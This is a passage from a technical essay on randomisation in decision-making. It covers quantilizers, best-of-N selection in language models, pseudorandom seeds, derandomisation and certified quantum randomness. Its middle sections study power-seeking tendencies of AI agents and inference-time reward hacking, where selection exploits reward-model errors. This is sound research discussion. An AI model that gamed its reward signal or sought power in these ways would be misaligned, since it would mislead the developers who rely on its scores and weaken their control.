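| Quantilize with q = 0.045 | 955.8 | 977.0 | 966.4 |
| Take the top action | 0 | 999.0 | 500.0 |
| Take the second action | −1 | 998.0 | 998.5 |

With a uniform prior, every option has an expected cost of 1, so the agent should take the action with the highest estimate. With the suspicious prior, it should take the second action. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 does worse because it still takes the suspect action a tenth of the time. Sampling is better only by the worst-case standard.

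The bound holds whatever the size of the hidden cost, but the best value of q depends on that size. In this example, a q of 0.045 gives the best worst case. If the hidden cost were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the best q would be about 0.45. Designers who know nothing about the possible damage can't tell which value to use.

Supporters of maximisation can therefore say that the agent should reason about its own errors. If it knows how they are distributed, it can calculate how far down the list to go and take that action without randomising. But small changes in the assumed distribution may change the answer a great deal, especially if very large errors are possible. According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, the optimality result is useful when it is easy to specify a policy known to be safe but hard to say anything about the cost except that it is never negative. In the example,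 sampling is justified only if the agent has no opinion about which action is costly, and distrusting the top score is already enough of an opinion to choose without sampling.

### Does a quantilizer have to sample?

The cost bound assumes that the cost function is fixed independently of the draw. Choosing among ten equally likely actions requires only a digit from 0 to 9. A seeded pseudorandom generator or the second hand of a clock can supply that digit, as long as it is independent of the costs.

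Once the programmer has fixed the seed, the quantilizer will take one particular action, and some cost function would assign that action a cost of 1,000. The guarantee of 100 holds for someone who doesn't know the seed and considers it unrelated to the costs. Quantum noise would be no different, since the guarantee also no longer holds once the designers have seen the result.

A pseudorandom generator isn't good enough if someone who can influence the costs knows the seed. A rival trader could use it to work out which plan the agent will carry out and prepare a trap for that plan. The agent mustn't choose the seed either. If it can try thousands of seeds and keep the one that leads to the highest-scoring action, it is a maximiser again, however good the generator is.

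The length of the seed can also matter. A language model's base distribution may cover more possible texts than there are atoms in the universe, but a 32-bit seed can produce at most about 4.3 billion of them. Each text it can produce then has a probability of at least one in 4.3 billion, which is far above the cap for most long texts. Strictly, this breaks the bound, because a cost function could assign high costs to exactly the texts that the generator can reach. But something in the world would have to single those texts out, in effect by running the same generator. A short seed would cause no trouble for ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice.

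### Repeated decisions

The absent-minded driver needed a fresh draw at each junction, but fresh draws can make a quantilizer more dangerous. Suppose the agent faces the thousand-action problem 100 times, and the costly action is among the ten that it keeps. If it draws afresh each time, the probability that it takes the costly action at least once is 99.997%. If it draws once and repeats that action 100 times, the probability is only 10%. It takes the costly action ten times on average either way, so the difference doesn't matter if the costs simply add up, but it matters a great deal if a single occurrence would be disastrous, as with a market crash.

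The caps also multiply over a series of decisions. An agent that quantilizes each of T decisions separately can be up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely as the base to follow a particular sequence of actions. Suppose an agent with q = 1/8 and a uniform base twice names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. Both numbers will be above 7/8, which happens only one time in 64 under the base, so a disaster that occurs only when both numbers are that high becomes 64 times as likely.

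The agent could instead treat the pair of numbers as a single action and keep only the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. The disaster would then be at most 8 times as likely as under the base, but the average total would fall from 1.875 to about 1.667.

If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each decision, it is still at most 1/q times the base's. Taylor gave an example where this assumption can fail. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the base is a fair coin. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the result as a program. With q = 1/2, the cap lets the trader choose either action with certainty every minute. It could therefore write any program, including a dangerous one, although no single trade does any harm. Quantilizing the whole series as one decision would prevent this, but the agent would then have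 to rank sequences of a million trades.

### Trusting the base

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates quantilization with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. Choosing at random is very likely safe, while choosing as selectively as possible might leave only bad apples. A quantilizer can still be riskier than a purely random choice. If one action in 1,000 is disastrous, the bound permits a quantilizer with q = 0.01 to take such an action up to 10% of the time.

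*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, designers need a base distribution they can sample many times without ever getting a bad output, and nobody knows how to write one down. The natural substitute is a model trained to imitate people, but people sometimes do terrible things, and the model may imitate them badly in unfamiliar situations.

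A very good imitation would cause the opposite problem. If the model could predict exactly what a person would do, the base distribution would put all its probability on that action, and the quantilizer would have to take it, however low its score. A quantilizer has a range of actions to choose from partly because the model can't predict people exactly, so a better model would leave it with less to choose from. The wiki entry *Quantilization* calls the proposal "more of a theoretical tool" than a practical design.

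MIRI hoped that quantilizers would be less inclined than maximisers to seize resources, since a base distribution modelled on people would give such plans very low probability. The same distribution would also make a quantilizer less likely to build a maximiser to do its work, which an agent that only aims for a good enough result might do.

Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a reason for doubt. In its example from the video game Pac-Man, the player can die by running into a ghost, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Any utility function that ranks death first can be turned into two others that rank a fruit first, by swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's. Most utility functions therefore lead a maximiser to stay alive, which also keeps its options open. The same kind of argument covers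 any "retargetable" procedure, including choosing an ending at random, where "retargetable" roughly means that changing the procedure's parameters can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base in this analysis. In the Pac-Man example, such a quantilizer with q = 2/3 picks each of its two favourite endings with probability 1/2. It dies half the time if death is one of those two, and never if death ranks last. Averaged over all the rankings, it survives with probability 2/3, the same as a maximiser or a player who picks an ending at random.

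Sampling doesn't remove the tendency here because the uniform base already has it. But if a base that resembles human behaviour gives plans for seizing power a total probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will follow one with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per decision. This protection comes from the base and the cap, and a uniform base provides very little.

### Corrupted rewards and the best of N

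An agent's estimate of utility may be wrong because its sensors are faulty. Suppose the sensor reading at one location is 1 when the true reward is 0, while the readings at 20 other locations are correct and at least 0.9. An agent that always goes to the location with the highest reading gets nothing, while one that chooses at random among all 21 gets at least 0.857 on average. Choosing at random works here because the locations with high true rewards greatly outnumber the faulty one. Tom Everitt and co-authors studied this remedy in 2017 for agents that learn from corrupted rewards, and concluded that it works only partially and under certain assumptions.

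The same difficulty arises when developers use a reward model to improve a language model's answers. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The probability that a particular answer appears among the N samples is at most N times its base probability, so best-of-N is subject to the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. By the optimality result, the quantilizer's average score must be at least as high. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 100 averages about 0.990, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 averages 0.995.

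A larger N lets the answers depart further from the base, and their true quality can fall even while their scores keep rising. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the item's value the most. They prove that, as N grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Quality may therefore never decline, but if it rises and then falls, there is a single best N.

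Their remedies include soft best-of-N, which returns an answer at random from the N samples, with probabilities proportional to

e^(λ × score)

When λ is 0, every sample is equally likely to be chosen, and when λ is very large, the highest-scoring one is nearly always chosen. Another proposal is to draw N itself at random, which gives almost the best possible trade-off between the reward model's score and the average distance from the base.

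Developers also commonly penalise that distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, when they train a model on rewards. This protects less well than capping how much each answer's probability can rise. Suppose a model gives a 5% probability to an answer with a base probability of one in a million, and otherwise follows the base. Its KL divergence is about 0.49, while that of a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is about 4.6. The quantilizer is much further from the base by this measure, yet it could give the rare answer a probability of at most one in 10,000.

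Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model by its root-mean-square error ε on answers drawn from the base. An inequality they use implies that a quantilizer's expected score exceeds the true quality by at most ε/√q, or 10ε when q is 0.01. For best-of-N, the corresponding term in their guarantee is proportional to ε√N, which grows without limit as N increases, and they construct cases in which the loss grows this way.

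They propose a method that accepts each sampled answer with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. Like a quantilizer, it limits how much more likely any answer can become. Unlike in best-of-N, this limit doesn't depend on the number of samples, so generating more of them doesn't weaken the guarantee. On a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while their method's accuracy didn't fall.

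A developer can also correct the scores and still take the top answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this with a pessimistic score. Correcting the scores is close to what an expected-utility maximiser would do, because it uses information about the errors instead of randomising to guard against them.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on simulated robots. A control program proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a simulator predicted which would be safest and most useful. The researchers introduced errors into the simulator by adding noise to the predicted positions of objects, or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

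Over all 60 tasks, going from one proposal to 75 still helped slightly, raising the share of tasks the robots completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% when the simulator was accurate. But results got worse in some groups of tasks. In one group that tested safety around people, with an arm that responded too strongly in the simulator, safe completions fell from 82% to 70% as the number of proposals rose from 30 to 75.

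Soft selection raised the overall rate of safe completions from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. With noisy positions, the gain was only about one percentage point. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so differences of four or five points could be partly luck. Khattar and colleagues also tried four levels of randomness and found that none was best throughout. Picking the most successful level afterwards introduces a small winner's curse, because its measured success rate will tend to be too high.

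Correcting the scores was more effective in the group that tested safety around people. The robots completed 43 of 50 attempts safely with new weights for safety and progress, and 34 of 50 with soft selection and the original weights. The new weights made little difference over a wider set of tasks with the same simulator error, and they made the results worse with an arm that responded too weakly.

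## Pseudorandom numbers against physical randomness

A quantilizer can draw its actions with a pseudorandom generator as long as nobody who can influence the costs knows the seed. The poker player could use a hidden card, and the forgetful driver could use a clock. Still, a generator's output contains no more uncertainty than its seed. A program that stretches 256 random bits into a million has at most 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, far fewer than the number of possible results of a million coin tosses. This limit might lower an agent's expected utility if it uses the bits to calculate an answer or to keep an opponent guessing.

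### What coins add to a computer

De Leeuw, Moore and colleagues proved in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956) that a computer that can toss a fair coin can compute only the functions that a deterministic computer can. If a coin-tossing program gives the right answer with a probability above 1/2, a deterministic program can follow every possible series of tosses, add up the probabilities of those that lead to each answer, and stop when one answer's total exceeds 1/2.

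The result extends to infinite sequences, even if the machine seldom gets them right. Suppose it prints a particular sequence of zeros and ones with probability 0.3. The probability that its output matches the first n digits falls towards 0.3 as n grows, so beyond some point it is below 0.4. After that point, the machine prints the correct digits so far followed by the correct next digit with probability at least 0.3, and followed by the wrong one with probability less than 0.1. A deterministic program can store the digits up to that point and find each later digit by simulating longer and longer series of tosses until either 0 or 1 has a probability above 0.2 of following the digits already found.

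The proof works only if some particular sequence has positive probability, but a fair coin gives every infinite sequence probability zero. Bienvenu and Porter (2014) point out in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* that programs can print only countably many sequences. The probabilities of countably many such sequences still sum to zero, so tossing a coin forever almost surely produces a sequence that no program prints.

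Coin flips can therefore help with a task that many different sequences would complete. *Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects* (Rumyantsev and Shen, 2013) describes a probabilistic machine that may print a sequence with infinitely many ones, spaced so far apart that no program can compute an upper bound on where the next one will appear. Neither deterministic nor probabilistic machines can do some other tasks, such as extending the axioms of arithmetic to a consistent theory that proves or disproves every arithmetical statement.

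Uncomputable moves would protect Ann in an endless game of matching pennies if Bob could run every program. Suppose she picks her moves with a program. Bob gives every program a weight, so that the weights add up to at most 1, and in each round he predicts the move with more weight behind it. After the round, he discards the programs that were wrong. Each mistake removes at least half the remaining weight, so if Ann's program started with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, he makes at most 1,000 mistakes and wins all the other rounds. If she tossed a coin, he would win only half the time.

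No computer could play Bob's strategy, because it would have to determine which programs keep producing moves and which get stuck, which no program can do in general. Some program also always prints Ann's moves over a finite number of rounds, if only by storing the whole list. A real opponent's success depends on how many possibilities are left and how quickly the opponent can eliminate them.

### Whether random bits save time

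Random bits might still help a computer answer questions faster. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) recounts that by the 1980s random bits seemed to save an exponential amount of time on some problems. Nobody knew whether the saving was real or whether equally fast deterministic methods had yet to be found.

Computer scientists express this as a question about two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that a deterministic program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. BPP contains the problems that a program with random bits can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input. The 1/3 is arbitrary, since running the program 101 times and taking the majority answer lowers the error probability to below 1 in 1,000. But the definition must allow some error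 because, as *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) notes, a program that was right whatever bits it received could use a string of zeros instead.

Random bits make it easy, for example, to check whether two algebraic formulas are always equal. Multiplying them out may take exponentially many steps. It is quicker to pick a random whole number for each variable and compare the results. If the formulas have degree at most d and aren't equal, the results will differ with a probability of at least 99% when the numbers are drawn from 1 to 100d. Nobody knows a deterministic method that works in polynomial time for all formulas.

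A fixed string of bits could work as well as a random one. Suppose the inputs are n bits long, and repeating the algorithm has lowered the probability of error on each to below 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so a random string fails on fewer than one on average, and some string must fail on none. The same averaging argument showed that an expected-utility maximiser doesn't need to randomise. The argument doesn't provide a quick way to find such a string, but with a few more repetitions almost every string works, so it is easy to find one by drawing at random.

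A good enough generator would make even a random draw of the seed unnecessary. Suppose a program uses 1,000 random bits, but works almost as well with the output of a generator that has a 20-bit seed. A deterministic program can then try all 2²⁰ seeds, about a million, and take the majority answer, whereas it could not feasibly try all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the 1,000-bit strings.

*Hardness as Randomness*, a survey of this work, credits Andrew Yao with the idea of building such generators from hard problems. The generator takes a yes-or-no function that is very hard to compute, applies it to many overlapping parts of the seed, and outputs the answers. A fast program that could distinguish these answers from coin tosses could also predict one of them better than chance. It would then be possible to compute the function quickly and be right more often than chance, which is impossible if the function is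 hard enough. The generator itself has time to compute the function because the seed is so short.

Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved that generators of this kind exist, and that P = BPP, if some problem that takes exponential time also requires exponentially large circuits. Nobody has proved that such a problem exists. John Gill, who introduced BPP, conjectured that P and BPP differ. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* reports that the question is still open and that most computer scientists now believe the classes are equal, "but do so through clenched teeth". They find the assumption about circuits much easier to believe than Gill's conjecture. When *Hardness as Randomness* appeared, known theorems didn't rule out the opposite extreme, that BPP contains every problem solvable in exponential time.

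A proof that P = BPP would be hard to find because it would settle old questions about circuits. According to *Leakage-Resilient Hardness Equivalence to Logspace Derandomization* (2023), a fast deterministic test for whether two formulas are equal would imply that one of two well-known kinds of problem has no small circuits. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass have since found a type of hardness that exists exactly when P = BPP.

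Even if the classes turned out to differ, programs wouldn't necessarily need physical randomness. Every fast deterministic method would fail on some inputs, but an agent with a prior over inputs could still do as well on average with some fixed string of bits.

### Seeds that an opponent can't recover

A pseudorandom generator used only to save time can run slower than the programs that cannot distinguish its output from true randomness. An agent with an opponent needs a generator whose output stays unpredictable even to programs that run much longer than the generator does, because the opponent may spend far longer predicting a move than the agent spends choosing it.

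A cryptographic generator is a fast program whose output no polynomial-time observer can distinguish from coin tosses, as long as the seed is random and secret. Yao proved in 1982 that this is equivalent to unpredictability, which means that such an observer, having seen all the earlier bits, can guess the next one with only slightly better than even odds.

These generators rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, describe a generator that uses a one-way function f, which turns each string of bits into a different string of the same length. The seed has two halves, x and y. The generator computes f(x), f(f(x)) and so on, and from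 each result it produces one bit:

1. It selects the digits of the result in the positions where y has a 1.
2. It produces a 1 if the sum of those digits is odd, and a 0 if it is even.

It then outputs the bits in reverse order, so an observer would have to invert f to calculate the next bit.

Johan Håstad and three colleagues proved that cryptographic generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but a proof would also settle a major open problem in computer science by showing that P differs from NP.

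### How many random bits a long game needs

In equilibrium, each player of matching pennies tosses a fair coin in every round, so n rounds take n random bits. Suppose Bob has only k random bits. Ann knows how he turns them into moves, but not what they are. Budinich and Fortnow show that if she has unlimited computing power, she can win at least n − k more rounds than she loses, on average. She lists Bob's 2ᵏ possible strings of bits and crosses out those that conflict with his moves so far. In each round, she plays the side that Bob would play under most of the remaining strings.

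If half the strings predict heads, Ann's expected payoff in that round is 0, but she learns one bit because she can then cross out half of them. If three-quarters predict heads, she expects to win 0.5 and to learn about 0.81 bits. If all of them do, she wins 1 and learns nothing. Her expected winnings plus the bits she expects to learn are always at least 1 per round, and she can learn at most k bits in total. If Bob uses a 256-bit seed for a million rounds, then on average she wins at least 999,744 more rounds than she loses, without tossing a coin herself.

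Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extend this to all two-player zero-sum games. A player who needs β random bits for an equilibrium in one round needs at least nβ for n rounds.

Games with some common interest may need far fewer random bits. In one of their examples, the players can play matching pennies, cooperate for 3 each, or punish each other. They agree to cooperate in every round except the last, when they play matching pennies. If either player breaks the agreement, the other punishes in every remaining round. A player who breaks it gains at most 3 at first and loses at least 3 afterwards, so neither can profit. Each player needs only one random bit, however long the game lasts.

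Against a 256-bit seed, Ann's method would need a list far too long for any real computer. Budinich and Fortnow prove that two players limited to polynomial time can come very close to equilibrium with few random bits if and only if one-way functions exist. If such functions do exist, √n random bits each, or any other fixed positive power of n, would be enough for a game of n rounds, provided n is large enough. For a million rounds, √n is 1,000, but the theorem doesn't specify how long the game has to be.

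Hubáček and colleagues show that without one-way functions, Ann can do better than equilibrium play if the number of random bits Bob uses grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because she can learn enough about those bits in polynomial time. This holds for every two-player zero-sum game in which neither player has a move that is always at least as good as the others. Their proof guarantees her a real advantage in only one round, and they leave open how much more she could gain.

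If Bob has more computing time than Ann, and a further assumption about hard problems holds, a seed whose length grows only with the logarithm of n is enough for him. A 40-bit seed, for example, has about a trillion possible values. That might be too many to try for an opponent who must reply within a millisecond, but not for one with a large computer and an hour.

### Harvesting noise

A pseudorandom generator needs a seed, which a hardware generator can supply by measuring something noisy, such as thermal fluctuations in a circuit, and converting the measurements into bits. According to *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (Liu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025), every physical source produces biased or correlated bits, so the hardware generator also has to process them.

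John von Neumann suggested removing bias by reading the bits in pairs, writing 0 for every 01 and 1 for every 10, and discarding 00 and 11. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, the pairs 01 and 10 both have probability 0.24, so the output is fair. But the method relies on the bits being independent. If each bit tends to repeat the one before, the next pair kept after a 01 is more likely to be 10 than 01, so the output tends to alternate.

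More powerful methods can handle some correlations, but they need a reliable model of the source. Liu, Niroula and colleagues note that no processing can restore unpredictability after someone has tampered with the device. In *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024) also mention the risks of side channels that leak the bits and backdoors that let an outsider control them.

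Seeds can also repeat. From 2006 to 2008, a faulty edit to the OpenSSL encryption software in the Debian operating system made the seed depend almost entirely on a process number. This number had at most 32,768 values, so an attacker could try them all. Many machines also produced identical keys, just as copies of an agent produce identical numbers when they restart a generator from the same seed.

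A defective source may be adequate for some decisions. If the absent-minded driver's die made him exit with probability 0.3 instead of 1/3, his expected payoff would fall by only about 0.003. In matching pennies, however, if Ann's coin landed heads 60% of the time and Bob knew about the bias, she would lose an average of 0.2 per round.

### Certified randomness

A customer who buys random numbers can't tell by inspecting them whether the supplier ran a pseudorandom generator and kept the seed. Certified randomness lets the customer rule this out without trusting the device that made the numbers. Two kinds of experiment have produced certified randomness, each under its own assumptions.

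Kavuri and colleagues used entangled photons to run a public randomness beacon. A source sends the two photons of each pair to separate stations about 110 metres apart. Each station chooses between two measurements at random and records the result before a signal from the other station could reach it. Over many trials, the results are more strongly correlated than they could be if the photons had carried predetermined results. This limits how well anyone could have predicted the results.

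The argument requires four assumptions:

1. No signal travels faster than light.
2. The stations choose their measurements independently of the devices.
3. The experimenters' measurements of time and distance are accurate.
4. The recording equipment is secure and works properly.

The beacon's security doesn't assume any limit on an adversary's computing power. Each run takes 15 million trials, and a successful run produces 512 nearly uniform bits. In the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 runs succeeded. Three organisations share the work and publish linked records, so that none of them can secretly alter the results. Because the beacon publishes its bits, they suit lotteries and jury selection but not secret moves in a game.

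Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, tested a quantum computer over the internet. A customer sends it random quantum circuits, and for each one it must quickly return a string of 56 bits drawn from the distribution the circuit defines. The customer later uses supercomputers to score a random subset of the strings. The score is near 1 if the strings fit the circuits perfectly and near 0 if they are unrelated to them.

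The machine averaged 2.15 seconds per string and scored 0.32 on the 1,522 strings the researchers checked. Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate one circuit. The researchers concluded that at least 1,297 of the 30,010 strings must have come from a quantum computer, and certified 71,313 random bits.

That figure assumes an adversary with a perfect quantum computer and four times Frontier's power. At six times that power, the certified amount falls almost to zero. The analysis also assumes that the adversary either samples each circuit honestly or simulates it with the best methods known to the customer. Checking the strings took more than a day of supercomputer time, and the rate was about one random bit per second. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues say that the slow rate and the many assumptions rule out immediate practical use.

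The experiment also relied on pseudorandom numbers. It generated all its circuits from a 32-bit seed, and a machine that recovered the seed could have predicted the circuits to come.

*Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) objects to certificates that depend on claims about what ordinary computers can't simulate. It argues that researchers often extrapolate such claims from smaller circuits, and that a dishonest supplier could fake the evidence. The first objection is weaker here because the researchers checked some of the full-sized circuits directly. But a supplier with a secret, much faster simulation method could still have passed the test.

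Liu, Niroula and colleagues left less time for cheating. Their customer sends the circuit layer by layer and waits until the end to reveal which measurement to make. The whole exchange takes about 0.9 seconds, but only 30 milliseconds remain after the last instruction. Light can travel 4,500 kilometres and back in that time, so a more distant adversary couldn't reply soon enough. The quantum machine returned results for 23,651 circuits with 64 qubits each, of which only 53 were late, and scored 0.586.

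They used the result to improve a weak private source. A source's entropy rate runs from 0 (completely predictable) to 1 (perfectly random) and is based on an adversary's best chance of guessing its output. Earlier experiments that didn't trust the devices needed a rate of at least 0.98. Theirs worked with a rate below 0.5, under assumptions about the adversary's computing power. Those assumptions have to hold only during the experiment, so the bits remain secure if the assumptions fail later. A pseudorandom generator can't provide this security, because anyone who works out the seed years later can reproduce every bit.

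An agent that trusts its own hardware doesn't need a certificate that its bits are random. *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* points out that there are easy ways to extract random bits from a physical source that the user can trust.

### Who could predict the draw?

To decide whether a source is good enough, an agent should ask who would gain by predicting it, what they know and how much they can compute. Here are some examples:

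| Use | Who would gain by predicting it | What they know and can compute | A source that would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forgetful driver's exit | Nobody | Irrelevant | The second hand of a clock |
| Shuffling a list before sorting it | Usually nobody | Irrelevant | An ordinary pseudorandom generator |
| One penalty kick | The goalkeeper | The kicker's habits, and a few seconds' thought | The last digit of a hidden stopwatch |
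| A million rounds of matching pennies against a computer | The opponent | The generator and all past moves, with realistic computing power | A cryptographic generator with a secret 256-bit seed |
| The same game against an opponent with unlimited computing power | The opponent | Everything except the random bits | A million secret random bits |
| A public lottery | The organiser and anyone with a ticket | Possibly the equipment itself | A certified beacon, read after ticket sales close |

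Only the cases in the last two rows need more than a clock or a good program, and neither strictly requires chance. The million secret bits could be years old, like the number in the envelope that would protect the woman from Death. In practice, measuring a physical process is the obvious way to get that many bits.

The agent also has to consider how long the draw must stay unpredictable. The kicker's stopwatch reading only has to be unpredictable until the kick. But someone can store an encrypted message today and wait for computers fast enough to find the seed of the generator that made its key.

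## Quantum machines: entanglement, computation and branching worlds

In all these uses, a quantum device is only a good source of secret bits. But entangled particles can also link the answers of people who cannot communicate, and a quantum computer can speed up some calculations. On one reading of quantum theory, a quantum coin sends the agent down both paths. Any of these could raise an agent's expected utility, though not necessarily because the device is random.

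### Partners who can't communicate

Ann and Bob, who were opponents in matching pennies, are now partners. A referee sends a random bit x to Ann and another, y, to Bob. Each must reply with a bit, without knowing what the other received. They win by giving different replies if x and y are both 1, and the same reply otherwise. This is the CHSH game, named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who described it as a physics experiment in 1969 (IBM Quantum, *CHSH game*).

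A fixed plan gives each player a reply to 0 and a reply to 1. For a plan to win in every case, Ann's reply to 0 would have to match both of Bob's replies, and her reply to 1 would have to match Bob's reply to 0. All four replies would then be the same, and the players would lose when both bits were 1. So every fixed plan loses in at least one of the four equally likely cases. Always replying 0 loses in only one, so a fixed plan can win at most 75% of the time.

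Tossing coins doesn't help, even if both players see the same coins. The coins only pick one of the 16 plans, and each plan wins with probability at most 0.75, so the average over plans is also at most 0.75.

They can do better with a pair of entangled photons, one for each player. Each player measures the polarisation of their own photon at some angle and gets a 0 or a 1. Both results are equally likely, but Ann's result matches Bob's with probability cos²(d), where d is the difference between their angles. Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, give angles that work equally well in all four cases:

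| x, y | Ann's angle | Bob's angle | Difference | Replies match | Players win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0° | 22.5° | 22.5° | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| 0, 1 | 0° | −22.5° | 22.5° | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| 1, 0 | 45° | 22.5° | 22.5° | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| 1, 1 | 45° | −22.5° | 67.5° | 14.6% | 85.4% |

No coins could produce these correlations. With coins, all four possible replies exist in each round, although the referee asks for only two. If Ann's reply to 1 differs from Bob's reply to 1, at least one of three other pairs must also differ: Ann's reply to 1 and Bob's to 0, Bob's to 0 and Ann's to 0, or Ann's to 0 and Bob's to 1. Each of these pairs differs 14.6% of the time, so Ann's and Bob's replies to 1 can differ at most 43.9% of the time. With the photons, they differ 85.4% of the time.

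Physicists summarise such correlations with a number S. For each pair of questions, they subtract the probability that the replies differ from the probability that they match. They add the first three results and subtract the fourth. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) gives the probability of winning as

½ + S/8

Fixed plans and coin flips can't raise S above 2. Boris Tsirelson proved that entangled particles can't raise it above 2√2, or about 2.83, so players who share them can win at most 85.4% of the time. A hypothetical device could reach 4 and win every time without letting either player send a message, but no known physical system does this.

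### Why the photons help

Ann and Bob would also win every time if Ann replied 0 and Bob replied 1 exactly when both bits were 1. They can't carry out this plan because Bob doesn't know Ann's bit. The premise that the agent can carry out any fixed plan is false here, as it is for the absent-minded driver.

Brandenburger and La Mura (2011), in *Team Decision Problems with Classical and Quantum Signals*, prove that an agent who remembers everything gains nothing from any signal, classical or quantum, that is independent of the state. So if one person received both bits and sent both replies, the photons would be useless. When information is missing but nobody is absent-minded, flipping coins still can't beat the best fixed plan, but measuring entangled particles sometimes can.

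Entanglement does require the players to be unable to predict their results. If they could predict every result for every choice of angles, and neither player's result depended on the other's angle, they would be following one of the 16 plans and would win at most 75% of the time. They could win more often only if at least one player's result depended on the other's angle. That player could then work out the other's bit from the result, which would amount to receiving a message, possibly faster than light. The same reasoning underlies the certified randomness from entangled photons in the previous section.

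But the results don't have to be truly random. A deterministic theory with hidden faster-than-light influences could also give 85.4%, provided Ann and Bob couldn't see the hidden values. They need the right correlation, and they must not know their own results in advance.

Sometimes entanglement removes all risk of losing. In the magic square game, a referee asks Ann to fill in one row or column of a 3 × 3 grid with zeros and ones, and asks Bob to fill in one of the same three cells. Rows must have an even sum, columns must have an odd sum, and Bob's entry must match Ann's. No complete grid can satisfy these rules, because the sum of all nine cells would have to be both even and odd. Cleve and colleagues show that the best fixed plan wins 17 times in 18, while players with two entangled pairs always win.

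The advantage can also grow over many rounds. Suppose Ann and Bob receive the bits for ten rounds of the CHSH game at once and must win them all. If they use the best fixed plan separately in each round, they succeed 5.6% of the time. They can do better by linking their replies across rounds, but *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game* (2026) proves that without entanglement they succeed at most ((1 + √5)/4)¹⁰ of the time, or about 12%. With entangled photons, they succeed 20.5% of the time.

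Brandenburger and La Mura suggest an application to high-speed trading. A signal takes about 40 milliseconds to travel between New York and Shanghai, but an exchange accepts a new trade every half millisecond. Ann and Bob each have to sell one of three assets, picked at random, on one of two markets. If they use the same market, each gains m if they sell different assets and loses a larger amount M if they sell the same asset. If they use different markets, they neither gain nor lose anything.

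Under the best fixed plan, they never sell the same asset on the same market, and each earns 4m/9 on average. With entangled particles, they can always choose opposite markets when they have the same asset, and choose the same market three-quarters of the time when their assets differ. Each then earns m/2 on average, which is one-eighth more.

### Quantum versions of ordinary games

Entangled photons don't change the rules of the CHSH game, but many proposals for quantum games do change the rules. In one influential example, which Jens Eisert, Martin Wilkens and Maciej Lewenstein published in 1999, a referee entangles two particles and gives one to each player. The players move by performing operations on their particles. The referee then takes the particles back, reverses the entangling step and measures them, and the result determines the payoffs. Some of the operations correspond to ordinary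 moves or mixtures of them, but others don't.

*Application of the EWL protocol to decision problems with imperfect recall* (Frąckiewicz, 2010) applies this protocol to the absent-minded driver. Because the driver can't tell the junctions apart, he performs the same operation on both particles. If he uses only the operations that correspond to ordinary moves, he can expect at most 4/3, as with a fresh draw at each junction. The full range of operations raises this maximum to 2. On a road with four junctions, where home is off the last exit and worth 20, the maximum rises from about 2.46 to 5.

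The driver could get the same payoffs without quantum particles. A red sign at one junction and a green one at the other, in an order he didn't know, also gave him an expected payoff of 2. Brandenburger and La Mura point out too that an ordinary signal is enough to reach 2. On the longer road, he could exit at a single red sign placed at random at one of the four junctions. He would get home a quarter of the time, for an expected payoff of 5.

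In *Quantum entanglement, indistinguishability, and the absent-minded driver's problem* (2005), Cabello and Calsamiglia defend the quantum version, in which the driver measures one of two entangled particles at each junction and exits or continues according to the result. This also gives him an expected payoff of 2. They argue that ordinary signs, or two seeded generators that always disagree, would break the rules because the driver could find out beforehand which one was at which junction. With an entangled pair, he has nothing to find out beforehand. This difference matters if the rules must make it impossible in principle for him to recognise the junctions. But if someone else shuffles the signs and doesn't tell him the order, his probabilities and expected payoff are the same as with the particles.

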